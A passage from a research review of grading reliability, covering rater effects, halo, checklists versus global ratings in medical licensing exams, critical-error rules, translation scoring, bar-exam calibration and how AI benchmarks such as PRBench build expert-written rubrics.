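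Training does not reliably remove differences between raters either. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) points to research in which strong rater effects persisted despite strict quality control, and recommends planning for them when calculating final scores. Kuo describes a study by Chi (2001) in which four raters scored 43 social studies reports both holistically and analytically. Their severity differed significantly under holistic scoring (p = 0.03) but not under analytic scoring (p = 0.39). With so few raters and reports, the analytic result is weak evidence that the raters were equally severe under that method.

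### How many levels can a grader use?

A 100-point scale has more levels than teachers can use consistently. Jönsson and Balan describe early experiments in which Starch and Elliott had 142 teachers mark two English papers on such a scale. The marks ranged from 60 to 97 on one paper and from 50 to 97 on the other. Almost a century later, Brimi (2011) repeated the exercise with teachers trained in assessing writing and got marks from 50 to 93. Ranges across so many teachers exaggerate the typical disagreement, but individual teachers were also inconsistent. When Eells (1930) had 61 teachers mark history and geography work twice, 11 weeks apart, only about a quarter gave the same mark again on most assignments.

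A scale with too few levels loses information. If quality is normally distributed and the boundaries between levels are optimally placed, two levels preserve 64% of the variance, four preserve 88% and eight preserve 97%, so most of the gain comes from the first few levels. A single yes-or-no criterion is crude by this standard, but a rubric with many of them can still produce a finely graded total.

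In *Using rating augmentation to expand the scale of an analytic rubric*, Penny, Johnson and Gordon (2000) tested a way to add levels to a rubric without finding new benchmark papers. Raters scored 120 papers from Georgia's eleventh-grade writing assessment on four aspects of writing, each with four levels illustrated by benchmark papers. If a paper seemed slightly better or worse than the benchmark at its level, the rater added a plus or a minus, which tripled the number of possible marks. Most indices of reliability tended to improve, but the percentage of exact and adjacent agreement fell.

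Both changes follow from how the scale works. Suppose a paper lies near the boundary between 2 and 3. On the original scale, one rater gives 2 and another gives 3, a full level apart. With augmentation they might give 2+ and 3−, only a third of a level apart. However, two raters who both gave a plain 3 may now split between 3 and 3+, which lowers exact agreement. Percentage agreement is therefore a poor way to compare scales of different lengths, whether the graders are people or language models. Even on one scale, the definition of agreement matters a good deal. The Swedish teachers' 20-point gap in exact agreement shrinks to 4 points when neighbouring grades count as a match.

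The number of levels that graders can tell apart depends on who the graders are. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026), two intensively trained experts used five-level scales to mark stories by sixth graders learning English under the Swiss curriculum. Their reliability was between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the criterion. Trainee teachers used the same scales after a brief introduction, and their marks correlated with the experts' at only 0.34 to 0.60.

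### The halo effect

Separate marks improve reliability partly because random mistakes cancel out when someone adds them up. This works only if the mistakes are separate too. If a grader makes errors of similar size on $n$ criteria, and the errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent marks:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

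If a grader marks nine criteria and the marks have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they are equivalent to 1.8 independent marks.

The main reason to expect correlated errors is the halo effect, in which an overall impression, or one conspicuous feature, affects the marks for everything else. Trüb and colleagues describe several experiments that demonstrate this by changing only one feature of a text. When Jansen and colleagues (2021) varied the quality of the spelling, marks changed on five other criteria, including vocabulary and support for arguments. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) found that, even with a rubric, raters gave high content marks to a cleanly written text that didn't address the required content, and marked down the content of a text that covered the material but had poor grammar and spelling.

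Experiments with altered texts can establish cause and effect, but only for the few texts altered. Trüb and colleagues therefore used 34 unaltered stories. Each of 200 trainee teachers marked four of them on nine criteria, and the analysis used 772 judgments per criterion. For each criterion, a regression predicted the trainees' marks from the experts' marks on all nine. Ideally, the experts' punctuation marks alone would predict the trainees' punctuation marks, and likewise for the other criteria.

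At least two other criteria influenced the trainees' marks on each criterion. The experts' marks for vocabulary and for spelling each predicted the trainees' marks on seven of the eight other criteria. The trainees' marks for grammatical correctness correlated with the experts' at 0.50. Once the other criteria were in the model, however, the experts' mark for grammar had a coefficient of only 0.10, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.27 for spelling and 0.24 for vocabulary. The trainees seem to have ranked the stories fairly well for grammar because pupils who spell well and know more words also tend to write better grammar. A pupil with good grammar and bad spelling would therefore probably have received too low a mark for grammar.

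The study's design may explain some of this. The trainees gave each story an overall mark before they saw the nine criteria, which could have influenced the separate marks they gave afterwards. Also, 77% of them had never assessed English texts before. The expert marks contain errors too, and when criteria are closely related, errors in one predictor can make another look more influential than it is. The experiments with altered texts don't have this problem with predictors, so the halo is hard to doubt, but its size in ordinary marking is uncertain.

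An overall impression can also affect a mark after the grader has applied the criteria. In *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, Moons and Vandervieren say that a main reason assessors disagree when marking handwritten mathematics is that the grade the scheme produces may not match what the assessor thinks the answer deserves. They designed a system in which assessors tick small, preset feedback items that determine the grade. An assessor who can see the grade might go back and change a tick, so they tested whether hiding it improves agreement.

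Separate marks can carry distinct information despite the halo effect. In a study by Niemi and colleagues (2007) that Kuo describes, teachers of 886 ninth graders were randomly assigned to teach literary analysis, the organisation of writing, or a topic of their own choice. Pupils taught literary analysis improved at analysing conflict in a literary work, and those taught organisation scored higher on coherence and organisation. The marks would be very unlikely to have followed the teaching so closely if graders had based every mark on a single overall impression. *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* (2025) analysed 6,300 judgments by 315 trainee English teachers and found mostly medium to strong accuracy in ranking texts, for both analytic and holistic ratings.

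Halo probably affects some kinds of criteria more than others. Trüb and colleagues cite work by Lai and colleagues on science texts, in which halo affected marks for organisation most and marks for writing conventions, such as spelling and punctuation, least. A grader can spot a missing capital letter without forming a view of the whole text, but it is harder to judge organisation that way. Similarly, checking whether a memo cites a particular case should leave less room for halo than giving the memo a mark out of five for legal reasoning.

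### Picking the better of two

Comparative judgment does without marks altogether. A grader sees two answers and says which is better, then repeats this with other pairs, and a statistical model turns the decisions from all the graders into a scale. In the common Bradley–Terry model, each answer has a quality $\theta$, and the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

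An answer one unit better than the one it is compared with should win 73% of the time, and one two units better should win 88%. The model estimates the qualities that best explain the observed wins, and it doesn't need every pair to do so. Thirty answers make 435 pairs, but if each answer takes part in ten comparisons, graders make only 150 decisions.

Comparative judgment removes disagreement caused by differences in severity. Jönsson and Balan describe two imaginary assessors who put five pupils in the same order, although one always gives a lower grade. Their exact agreement is 0% and their rank correlation is 1. If they compared the pupils in pairs, they would agree wherever either had a preference, because a severe grader is equally severe to both answers. The real Swedish teachers disagreed in much the same way, so comparative judgment would probably have suited them.

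Comparative judgment has drawbacks that a rubric avoids. The scale has no fixed pass mark, and the best of thirty dangerous treatment plans still ranks first unless someone adds answers of known quality to the set. Because each decision is a single overall judgment, spelling and fluency can influence it as they influence a holistic mark, and there are no separate marks to check for the effect. Few studies have tested all three methods together, and their reliability figures are difficult to compare because the figure for comparative judgment usually describes the scale built from many graders' decisions, while kappa measures how closely two individual graders agree.

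### Agreement on the wrong mark

Nearly all these experiments measure success by how closely graders agree with each other. A bias that graders share will raise agreement while making the marks worse. Suppose the true quality of a set of essays has a variance of 1. Neat spelling, which is unrelated to quality here, sways every grader equally and adds a variance of 1 to the marks, and each grader's independent errors add 0.5. Two graders' marks then correlate at 0.80, but each grader's marks correlate with true quality at only 0.63. If training removes the spelling bias and changes nothing else, agreement between graders falls to 0.67 and the correlation with quality rises to 0.82. Researchers who measured only agreement would conclude that the training had done harm.

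Kuo's review cites studies that may show such a bias. Davidson, Howell and Hoekema (2000) found that teachers tended to give higher marks to students who shared their views, so like-minded examiners could agree closely because of their shared views rather than the quality of the work. Pomplun and colleagues (1998) found that longer responses on mathematics and reading tests tended to receive higher holistic marks, and that correct answers accounted for only a little over half of the variance in those marks. Russikoff (1995) found that university staff expected content to matter most in student writing, yet language use was the only factor that reliably predicted holistic scores in all the analyses.

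Examiners who give the same mark can still disagree about the work. If one gives a B for the argument and the other gives a B for the method, every agreement statistic counts this as agreement. *Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason?* (2024) uses interviews with ten examiners of undergraduate theses to examine the sources of inconsistency in both analytic and holistic judgment. It starts from the widely accepted finding that common criteria and aligned standards don't make the assessment of such complex work consistent.

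Measuring raters' accuracy requires an outside standard. Wind, in *Rater agreement, error, and accuracy*, used an expert committee's scores on 365 essays from a Georgia high school writing test to check how closely the usual indices of agreement and error correspond to the accuracy of 20 working raters. Trüb and colleagues also needed a standard, set by two experts, to discover that the trainees' marks for grammar mostly reflected spelling and vocabulary. Expert scores are still human judgments, so the comparison won't reveal any blind spot the experts share with the raters.

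## Records from licensing examinations: checklists, overall ratings and critical errors

Medical examiners have argued about separate marks and overall marks for half a century. *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE)*, a history of the best-known format, describes the clinical examination of the early 1970s as one long case and a series of short ones. In a 1974 critique, John Stokes recommended a checklist "to improve reliability". In an OSCE, every candidate goes through the same series of timed stations and performs a task at each, such as questioning an actor about a headache or stitching a model wound, while an examiner watches.

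Examiners use two kinds of score sheet. A checklist contains criteria written for a particular station, such as "asks when the pain started", usually marked yes or no. A global rating judges the quality of the whole performance, on one scale or on a few broad ones such as organisation and handling of instruments. Checklists are analytic and instance-specific, while global ratings are generic and closer to holistic scoring, so comparing the two changes both the specificity of the criteria and the scoring method. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa thesis, tried to address this by testing rating scales written for each case, because generic scales may represent clinical expertise too narrowly.

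### Thoroughness and expertise

In 1998, Regehr et al. reported on 53 surgery residents, with one to six years of postgraduate training, who operated on bench models at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then a global rating, and another gave only a global rating. Cronbach's alpha, which here measures how consistently candidates score across stations, was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the global ratings by the same surgeons and 0.85 for the global ratings by the surgeons who had no checklist.

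The checklist scores explained 58% of the variance in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71%, so the surgeons had noticed differences between less and more experienced residents that the checklists missed. Filling in a checklist first didn't make the global ratings more reliable or valid.

A year later, according to Mahmoud's *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (2023), Brian Hodges and others reported that experienced physicians scored lower than residents and students on the checklists but higher on the global ratings. Chumley, in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?* (2008), explains that experts reach a diagnosis in fewer steps and so leave more checklist items unticked. She also describes two students who see a patient with a headache. One asks about nausea and changes in vision because something the patient said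 suggested migraine, while the other asks every patient the same questions. Both get the same ticks, although only the first is reasoning about the case.

Chumley thinks the way checklists are written makes this worse. Experts vary widely in what they ask a given patient, so a panel that keeps only the items everyone accepts ends up with questions that need no knowledge of the disease, such as what medicines the patient takes. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* also reports that doctors who write checklists often disagree about the items and their weights. Chumley does not object to checklists for tasks with one best sequence, such as starting an intravenous line.

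Adding criteria for what experts do differently would help, but those criteria are hard to find. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) filmed 14 students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians in two interviews each, and classified every utterance. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the physicians said. Only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. The other differences were too subtle to count, so a rubric that relies on counting behaviors would miss them.

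The choice of scoring sheet also changes how candidates behave. Mahmoud describes a study by McIlroy and others in which students did better on the sheet they expected, whether checklist or global rating, and worse on the other. Those who expected a checklist asked strings of closed questions. They had worked out where the easy points were, as the incentive argument about sums predicts.

### Why later studies disagree

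Wood and Pugh object that the case against checklists rests mainly on two psychiatry stations. They compared checklist scores with global ratings at 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. At only one station did global ratings rise with training while checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. This is good evidence that checklists can track progress during training. It is weaker evidence about fully trained physicians, whose shortcuts caused the original problem with checklists, because none took part in the study.

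In the Danish study *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013), 15 interns, 15 cardiology residents and 15 consultants made ultrasound recordings of the same healthy man's heart. An expert who didn't know who had made each recording gave it an overall mark from 1 to 5, then scored it on a checklist worth up to 440 points. Both measures distinguished all three groups, and their correlations with level of expertise were almost equal (0.76 for the overall mark and 0.74 for the checklist).

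A second expert marked ten of the recordings, and the intraclass correlation between the two experts was 0.95 for checklist totals and 0.61 for global ratings. (The intraclass correlation measures agreement on a numerical scale, with 1 as perfect agreement.) The checklist was unusual because it measured quality as well as completeness. It graded features of each image from 1 to 5 and gave 0 for an image the physician hadn't recorded. When Nielsen and colleagues used the mean checklist score instead of the total, agreement fell to 0.66. Dividing every total by the same number wouldn't have changed the agreement, so the mean probably left out how many images each physician had recorded, which two experts can hardly disagree about.

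Even here, one consultant seems to have lost points for brevity. The lowest checklist total among the consultants was 109, one point below the typical intern's, although every consultant's recording was rated "adequate" or better overall.

Checklists looked much worse in emergency care. Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, studied 144 Dutch residents who each treated one simulated patient. The checklist listed the critical decisions in the case, and the examiner marked whether each was correct and on time. Its scores correlated at only 0.19 with a global rating out of 10. When eight raters marked videos of 22 of the residents, the intraclass correlation was 0.30 for whether decisions were correct, 0.39 for whether they were timely and 0.50 for the global rating. The raters, who were surgeons, anaesthetists, internists and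 emergency physicians, said afterwards that they disagreed about which checklist items were relevant.

The correlation of 0.19 probably understates how closely the two sheets agree. In three of the four cases the average checklist score was between 92% and 96%, which left little room for good residents to score higher than weak ones. In the fourth, a patient bleeding heavily after an injury, the average was 40%, though the global ratings were about as high as in the other cases. Much of the variation in checklist scores therefore came from which case a resident got, so pooling the cases would lower the correlation even if the two sheets agreed fairly well within each case.

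Raters can also agree closely when scoring emergencies. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* reports inter-rater reliability above 0.9 for both instruments in simulated emergencies with children, and stresses careful design and rater training.

For *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) had 12 raters mark videos of 12 students putting a halter on a cow, bandaging a horse, stitching skin, and putting on a surgical gown and gloves. Six raters had marked OSCEs before and six had not. Global ratings were more reliable than checklist scores in both groups, and the gap was larger among the inexperienced raters. But every rater filled in the checklist first, which may have made the global ratings more consistent.

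| Study | Checklist items | What the reliability figure covers | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regehr et al. | Specific to each operation | Consistency across eight stations | 0.79 | 0.89 and 0.85 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Graded 0 to 5 | Agreement between two experts | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Dankbaar and colleagues | Yes or no | Agreement among eight raters, for a single rater's marks | 0.30 and 0.39 | 0.50 |
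| Read and colleagues, experienced raters | Yes or no | Consistency across raters and stations | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Read and colleagues, inexperienced raters | Yes or no | Consistency across raters and stations | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The Danish and surgical results disagree partly because they measure different things. The Danish result measures agreement between two experts on the same recording, while the surgical result measures the consistency of a resident's scores across stations. A checklist can do well on the first and worse on the second because each station has its own list, and a candidate may know one list's contents better than another's. Global ratings use the same broad questions at every station, which helps consistency, though part of the gain could be a halo effect.

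Correlations between checklist scores and global ratings need the same care. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) compared the two for 93 medical students at 20 stations in Saudi Arabia. It reports shared variance, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.87 across stations, equivalent to correlations of about 0.59 to 0.93. Even the lowest correlation is far above the Dutch 0.19. In Mahmoud's study of 71 students, also in Saudi Arabia, the correlation was 0.86.

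In all three studies the same examiner filled in both sheets, so a halo effect can't explain why the Dutch figure is so low. The lack of spread in students' scores explains more of it. Khan and Khan's results by station show that their lowest figure came from a physical examination on which students averaged 98%, although their abstract links it to history-taking. One of their highest figures came from a history station where students averaged 35%. The pattern isn't perfect, since a procedure on which students averaged 89% had a figure of 0.79.

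The finding from the 1990s therefore seems right about checklists that count actions, when they are applied to people skilled enough to skip some of them. It doesn't show that dividing a judgment into criteria hides expertise. The Danish checklist had dozens of criteria and tracked expertise as well as the overall mark did, because each criterion allowed for degrees of quality. Grouping related checklist items into rating scales may also help. Mahmoud cites work by Pell and others in which this improved reliability.

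### Key features: scoring only the decisive steps

Written examinations had the same problem earlier. From the 1960s, medical boards in North America used patient-management problems, in which a candidate read the opening of a case and chose questions, physical examinations and tests from long lists. Each choice revealed a result and added or subtracted points. Cases had far more useful things to find out than decisions to make, so most of the points were for gathering information.

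In an invented case, a patient with known asthma arrives at hospital short of breath. Candidates get 1 point for each of 20 useful questions and tests, and 3 points for the right decision about admission. A candidate who completes all 20 but wrongly sends the patient home scores 20/23, or 87%. A candidate who completes eight well-chosen ones and correctly admits the patient scores 11/23, or 48%.

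Key-feature questions drop most of the checklist and keep only the key features. A key feature is a step that is critical to resolving the problem, especially one that candidates tend to get wrong. *Unlocking the Evaluation Objectives* (2022), a booklet on the assessment of Canadian family doctors, gives examples. For a patient whose asthma has suddenly worsened, one key feature is to rule out complications and other illnesses such as heart failure, and another is to decide between admission and discharge, taking into account the risk of recurrence. For a patient with symptoms of anxiety, the doctor should exclude serious physical disease before diagnosing an anxiety disorder.

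If the invented case has one question on each of the two asthma features, and both candidates think of heart failure, the thorough candidate scores 50% and the selective one 100%. Ordering extra tests no longer earns marks. The questions also usually limit how many answers a candidate may give, because a long enough list would otherwise include the right one.

The Medical Council of Canada's *CDM Guidelines* are written for the committees that set the clinical decision-making part of its qualifying examination. They cover two formats, in which candidates either write their own answers or choose from a short menu. The written format avoids giving candidates hints, but someone has to decide in advance which wordings and nearly correct answers deserve credit.

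Shorter cases also let an examination include more of them, which may matter as much as the better choice of criteria. Dankbaar and colleagues note that a candidate's scores on different cases rarely correlate above 0.1 to 0.3. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a total-score reliability of 0.80 would take about 10 cases at a correlation of 0.3 and 36 at 0.1. No examination has time for 36 long patient-management problems. Anyone who judges a professional or a language model on a handful of tasks with very detailed rubrics should worry about reliability for the same reason.

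Deciding which steps are decisive takes a lot of work. The College of Family Physicians of Canada assigned this to seven family physicians and an educational consultant, who met three or four times a year from 2000 to 2007 and produced 773 key features for 99 topics. A short key also leaves less room for error than a long one, because if the group picks the wrong two steps for asthma, there are no other criteria to offset the mistake.

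### Dangerous answers and must-pass items

A scoring key can also cancel all credit for a question if the candidate makes one harmful choice. Giving a sedative to an agitated patient in a severe asthma attack might be such a choice, since the drug can suppress breathing. The candidate can still pass the examination.

A stricter method counts dangerous answers across the whole paper and fails anyone who gives too many, whatever their total score. American specialty boards, including the one for anaesthesiology, tried scoring dangerous answers on written certifying examinations in the 1980s. The count is useful mainly if it identifies candidates whom the total score would have passed. If nearly all the dangerous answers come from candidates who would fail anyway, the extra rule changes few decisions and gives everyone else a new ground for appeal.

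It is also hard to set the limit on dangerous answers. Suppose a paper has 30 questions with a dangerous option, and a competent candidate has a 1% chance of picking each one by a slip. About 26% of competent candidates would then give at least one dangerous answer, but only about 0.3% would give three or more. Failing only candidates who give three or more protects competent ones from bad luck, but it also passes someone who firmly holds one mistaken belief that could kill a patient, because a multiple-choice answer doesn't show whether it came from a belief or a slip.

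Must-pass items apply the same idea to a performance that an examiner watches. For many years, the score sheets of the US National Registry of Emergency Medical Technicians had a column of points and, below it, a short list of critical errors, such as failing to call for transport of a badly injured patient within ten minutes. A candidate who made any one of these errors failed the station, regardless of points. Each critical item is therefore a gate, and one wrong verdict on it can change the result.

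The Dutch emergency course suggests the risks of such a rule. Its checklist consisted of decisions that experts considered critical, but residents passed or failed on the global rating, where they needed at least 6 out of 10. Residents treating the bleeding patient made only 40% of the critical decisions correctly and on time, yet their average global rating was 7.4. If each decision had been a must-pass item, hardly any of them could have passed. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether many of these decisions weren't critical or the examiners were passing residents who would have endangered a real patient.

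Must-pass verdicts would also have depended on who scored the resident. Examiners in the room gave the 22 filmed residents an average of 93% on the checklist, while video raters gave them 82%. On a list of seven or eight decisions, that is about half a decision missed according to the examiners and more than one according to the video raters.

Leaving critical errors out of the criteria is risky too. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and language models grade legal answers, describes a study based on Poland's examination for its public-procurement appeals board. The examining committee gave three judgments written by language models between 8 and 37 points out of 100, and failed them for what lawyers call cardinal errors. An automated grader that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments between 85 and 90.

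Under the German guidance that Nagl reviews, every marking sheet should define cardinal errors in advance and set the penalty for them, either minus points or a grade below the calculated one. Nobody tested whether such a rule would have caught the three Polish judgments. The rule also wouldn't resolve law examiners' disagreement about which errors should fail a script on their own, but deciding this before marking would at least mean that the same standard applies to every candidate.

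### Severity points in translation

Translation examiners often start from a perfect score and subtract points for each error, with more points for worse errors. No one has to predict the errors, because the source text fixes what the translation should convey.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a widely used scheme of this kind. Evaluators classify each error by type, such as accuracy, terminology or style, and by severity. A common scale gives 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. With equal weights for all types, the score is

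$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{total error points}}{\text{number of words}}\right)$$

The American Translators Association (ATA) uses a similar point system in its certification examination. Graders give each error 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points according to its effect on the usefulness of the translation, and may subtract up to 3 points from the total for exceptionally good solutions. A passage with 18 or more points fails.

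Take an invented 250-word leaflet for a medicine, with five errors. The points are illustrative, since graders could reasonably differ on some of them.

| Error | MQM points | ATA points |
|---|---|---|
| Missing comma | 1 | 1 |
| Clumsy phrase | 1 | 1 |
| Two different words for "tablet" | 1 | 1 |
| "Before meals" becomes "at mealtimes" | 5 | 4 |
| "Do not take with alcohol" loses its "not" | 25 | 16 |
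| **Total** | **33** | **23** |

The MQM score is 100 × (1 − 33/250), or 86.8, and the ATA passage fails. If the alcohol warning were intact, the MQM score would be 96.8 and the ATA passage would pass comfortably with a total of 7.

MQM still adds up severity points, so thirty-three missing commas would also give a score of 86.8. The same five errors in a 2,500-word document would give a score of 98.7, though the reversed warning is no less dangerous in a longer text. Many users of MQM therefore add a separate rule that any critical error fails the translation.

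The ATA scale comes closer to having a built-in gate. One 16-point error leaves room for only one more point, so in practice a passage with such an error nearly always fails. But a short passage with one 16-point error and no others would pass, as would one with four 4-point errors.

This approach is harder to apply to a diagnosis or a legal memo. A translator who leaves out a sentence has made an error because the sentence is in the original, but a lawyer who leaves out an argument may have judged it weak, so someone must decide beforehand whether a good memo needs it. Counting errors can also penalise one mistake several times, if a wrong answer to the first legal question makes the next three answers wrong. German examination law forbids this. Nagl explains that examiners must judge the later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision and penalise only new mistakes.

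### How bar examiners calibrate essay marks

Bar examiners, who admit lawyers to practice, have several graders mark thousands of essays. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. Averaging three professors' grades would give about 0.81 by the Spearman–Brown formula, but having three people read every essay is expensive.

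In a German mock examination in public law, the spread between graders' marks was 5.25 points without a shared marking scheme and 2.94 with one. The two conditions used different groups of graders, so some of the difference may come from the graders rather than the scheme.

Calibration is meant to make a single reading of each answer sufficient. Before marking begins, US bar graders typically mark a sample of real answers to the same question separately, then discuss their differences until they agree on what an answer at each level looks like. They keep some of these papers as benchmarks. Marks have traditionally been relative, so a 5 out of 6 means that the answer is better than most of the others, not that it contains a fixed share of the points.

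Most states then convert the essay marks to the scale of the multiple-choice section, whose difficulty examiners can hold steady from year to year by reusing questions:

$$E' = M + S \times \frac{E - m}{s}$$

Here $E$ is a candidate's essay total, $m$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of all the essay totals, and $M$ and $S$ are the same figures for the multiple-choice section. Suppose essays average 24 with a standard deviation of 4, and multiple-choice scores average 140 with a standard deviation of 15. An essay total of 28 is one standard deviation above average, so it becomes 155. If all the graders had been two points harsher, the candidate would have had 26 against an average of 22, which also becomes 155.

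The conversion removes severity that all the graders share. It doesn't correct the score of a candidate whose essay went to a grader harsher than the rest, or settle disagreements about which of two essays is better. Those problems need checks during marking. Nagl lists the checks used in high-stakes testing, including common scripts for calibration, hidden scripts with known scores to catch graders whose standards drift, and independent double grading with a further decision when the two marks differ. NextGen, the new US bar examination, has adopted such procedures for its written answers.

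Nagl also sees the bar examination moving towards marks that describe performance against a stated standard instead of against other candidates. Such marks are easier to explain to someone who has failed. They also make the hidden scripts more important. If a whole year's essays score low, the graders may have become harsher, and scaling the scores to the group's average would no longer correct for that.

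## How benchmark builders get experts to write a rubric for each task

Canada's family physicians took about seven years to write their key features, which examiners could then reuse with new cases. Benchmarks of open-ended work usually have a separate rubric for every task, so their builders must collect thousands of criteria in much less time. PRBench, the source of the wiretapping question, needed more than 19,000 criteria from its 182 contributors.

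### From a client's question to a list of weights

Akyürek and colleagues screened contributors by checking their CVs and testing them. Lawyers needed a JD (the American law degree) or a foreign equivalent. Finance contributors needed a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts, or at least six years of experience. Contributors wrote questions only on topics they knew well, drawing on problems from their own work or questions from clients. The builders discouraged exam-style questions.

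For about 30% of the questions, the contributor first exchanged messages with an AI model to build the background, and the rubric applies only to the final reply. The builders also encouraged contributors to hint at the jurisdiction when it mattered, because a lawyer who knows which state's law applies has fewer points to dispute when writing the rubric.

The contributor then wrote the criteria, typically 16 or 17 of them, describing the content of a perfect answer and the faults to penalise. They first gave each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a numerical weight. Each level allows only three or four weights, so two experts who choose the same level can't differ by more than 3 points. If one chooses "important" and the other "critically important", their weights could differ by as little as 1 point (7 and 8) or as much as 6 (4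 and 10). Akyürek and colleagues report no test in which two experts weighted the same criteria separately, so it is unclear how much the levels help.

The top level is meant for points an answer must include to address the question adequately. In the wiretapping rubric, at least 13 of the 23 criteria are at this level. By that definition, an answer that misses any one of them is inadequate, yet it could miss an 8-point one and still earn about 95% of the points. The experts seem to have used the level more loosely, for points a good lawyer would make.

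### The drafting rules

PRBench's contributors followed five rules. The table applies them to the wiretapping case. The bad criteria are invented, and the repaired ones are shortened from the real rubric.

| Rule | Bad | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "States that New Hampshire allows recording if one party consents" | "States that New Hampshire requires both parties to consent" |
| One point per criterion | "Recommends dismissal under the First Amendment and the New Hampshire Constitution" | Two criteria, one for each ground |
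| No overlap | "States that people may record police in public" and "States that the client could film an officer on duty in public" | "States the right to record police in public" and "Notes that a driveway is often open to public view" |
| Objective | "Explains the state's wiretapping law in enough depth" | "Notes that the state's statute differs from that of Massachusetts" |
| Self-contained | "Cites the leading federal appeals case" | "Cites Glik v. Cunniffe" |

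When one criterion requires more than one ground for dismissal, an answer that gives only one earns nothing, and the score doesn't show what was missing. Overlapping criteria penalise the same mistake twice. A criterion that requires "enough depth" leaves each grader to set the standard. If a criterion mentions "the leading case" without naming it, an automated grader has to know which case that is, so the score partly measures the grader's own legal knowledge.

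Other builders use nearly the same rules. For example, *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions, calls for three separate criteria for the use of a statute: citing the provision, identifying when it applies and applying it to the facts.

The rules can conflict, because splitting an argument into single points tends to create overlap. The wiretapping rubric gives 8 points for saying that the officer had no reason to expect to go unrecorded in public, 8 for saying the same about the client's home, and 8 for saying that he could expect no privacy in either place. A lawyer could defend each criterion, but together they give 24 points for one argument.

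Objectivity also has a drawback, because builders often achieve it by requiring a minimum number of items. A PRBench finance rubric gives 7 points for stating at least five key assumptions from a list of seven, and nothing for stating four. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web and write long reports, illustrates its drafting process with a question about social media. In the first draft, one criterion was whether the answer talked about "different stuff like politics". The final version requires at least five areas of society, such as mental health and the economy. Graders will agree more easily on the final version. But ResearchRubrics normally gives half the points for partly meeting a criterion, so a report that covers four areas thoroughly can get only half, while one that gives each of five areas a sentence may get them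 all.

The question changes along with the criteria. In the first draft, a user asks whether social media is good or bad for us and wants a simple answer. In the final prompt, the user asks the agent to examine the main areas of society and weigh the positive and negative effects in each. This makes the criterion fairer, but the benchmark no longer tests whether an agent would think to organise the answer that way.

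Examples within a criterion appear to help a little. When Sharma and colleagues removed them, agreement between automated and human graders on yes-or-no verdicts fell by 1 to 3 points of macro-F1. Rubric writers also need to state whether a list in a criterion is complete. Under the English version of LexRubric's grading instructions, an answer doesn't need to cover every item in a list introduced by "including", but in a worked example there, an answer fails for omitting items after "includes".

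### What 93.9% agreement leaves out

A second expert reviewed and edited each PRBench draft and sent comments to its author. The builders ran an automated check for criteria that broke the drafting rules and inspected a random sample by hand. Finally, a subject expert who hadn't written the task marked each criterion "agree" if it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, or "disagree" if it wasn't, and gave a short reason. The experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

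This figure is an approval rate and shouldn't be compared with agreement between graders. The author of a criterion presumably agrees with it, so only the other person's judgment varies, and Cohen's kappa would be exactly 0 whatever the approval rate. Still, the figure is good evidence that few criteria are plainly wrong. Questions have 17.6 criteria on average, so about one criterion per question is disputed.

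PRBench's rules call for a complete set of criteria, but the check can't detect omissions because experts approve each criterion separately. If the fever rubric lacked its most important criterion, the one about urgent medical care, a paediatrician could still approve all ten remaining criteria, for a rate of 100%.

The check also missed problems that depend on how criteria relate to one another. For example, two criteria can both be accurate and relevant but cover the same argument. The experts did not assess the weights either, so they could approve a criterion that deserved 3 points but had 10. They also did not check whether a better answer would receive a higher total.

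The objectivity rule was tested separately when experts applied the criteria to models' answers. Their agreement was limited, which suggests that many criteria that look objective still leave room for interpretation.

### What the labour buys

ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, is smaller than PRBench but has more criteria per task. Its figures in this table come from a comparison by Akyürek and colleagues.

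| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Average per task | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 1,100 | 19,356 | 18 | |
| LexRubric | 649 | 12,337 | 19 | About $154,000 |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | 26 | Over 2,800 hours |
| ProfBench | 80 | 2,448 | 31 | |

More criteria per task give a fuller picture of each answer, but they don't make up for having few tasks, and the same is true of medical examinations.

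For LexRubric, Chen and colleagues selected 622 of more than 50,000 real legal queries, partly for how complete and answerable they were. Legal experts wrote another 250 questions in the style of China's judicial examination. Before drafting rubrics, the experts agreed on standards for eight recurring situations, such as a question that lacks an important fact or a user who needs to act urgently.

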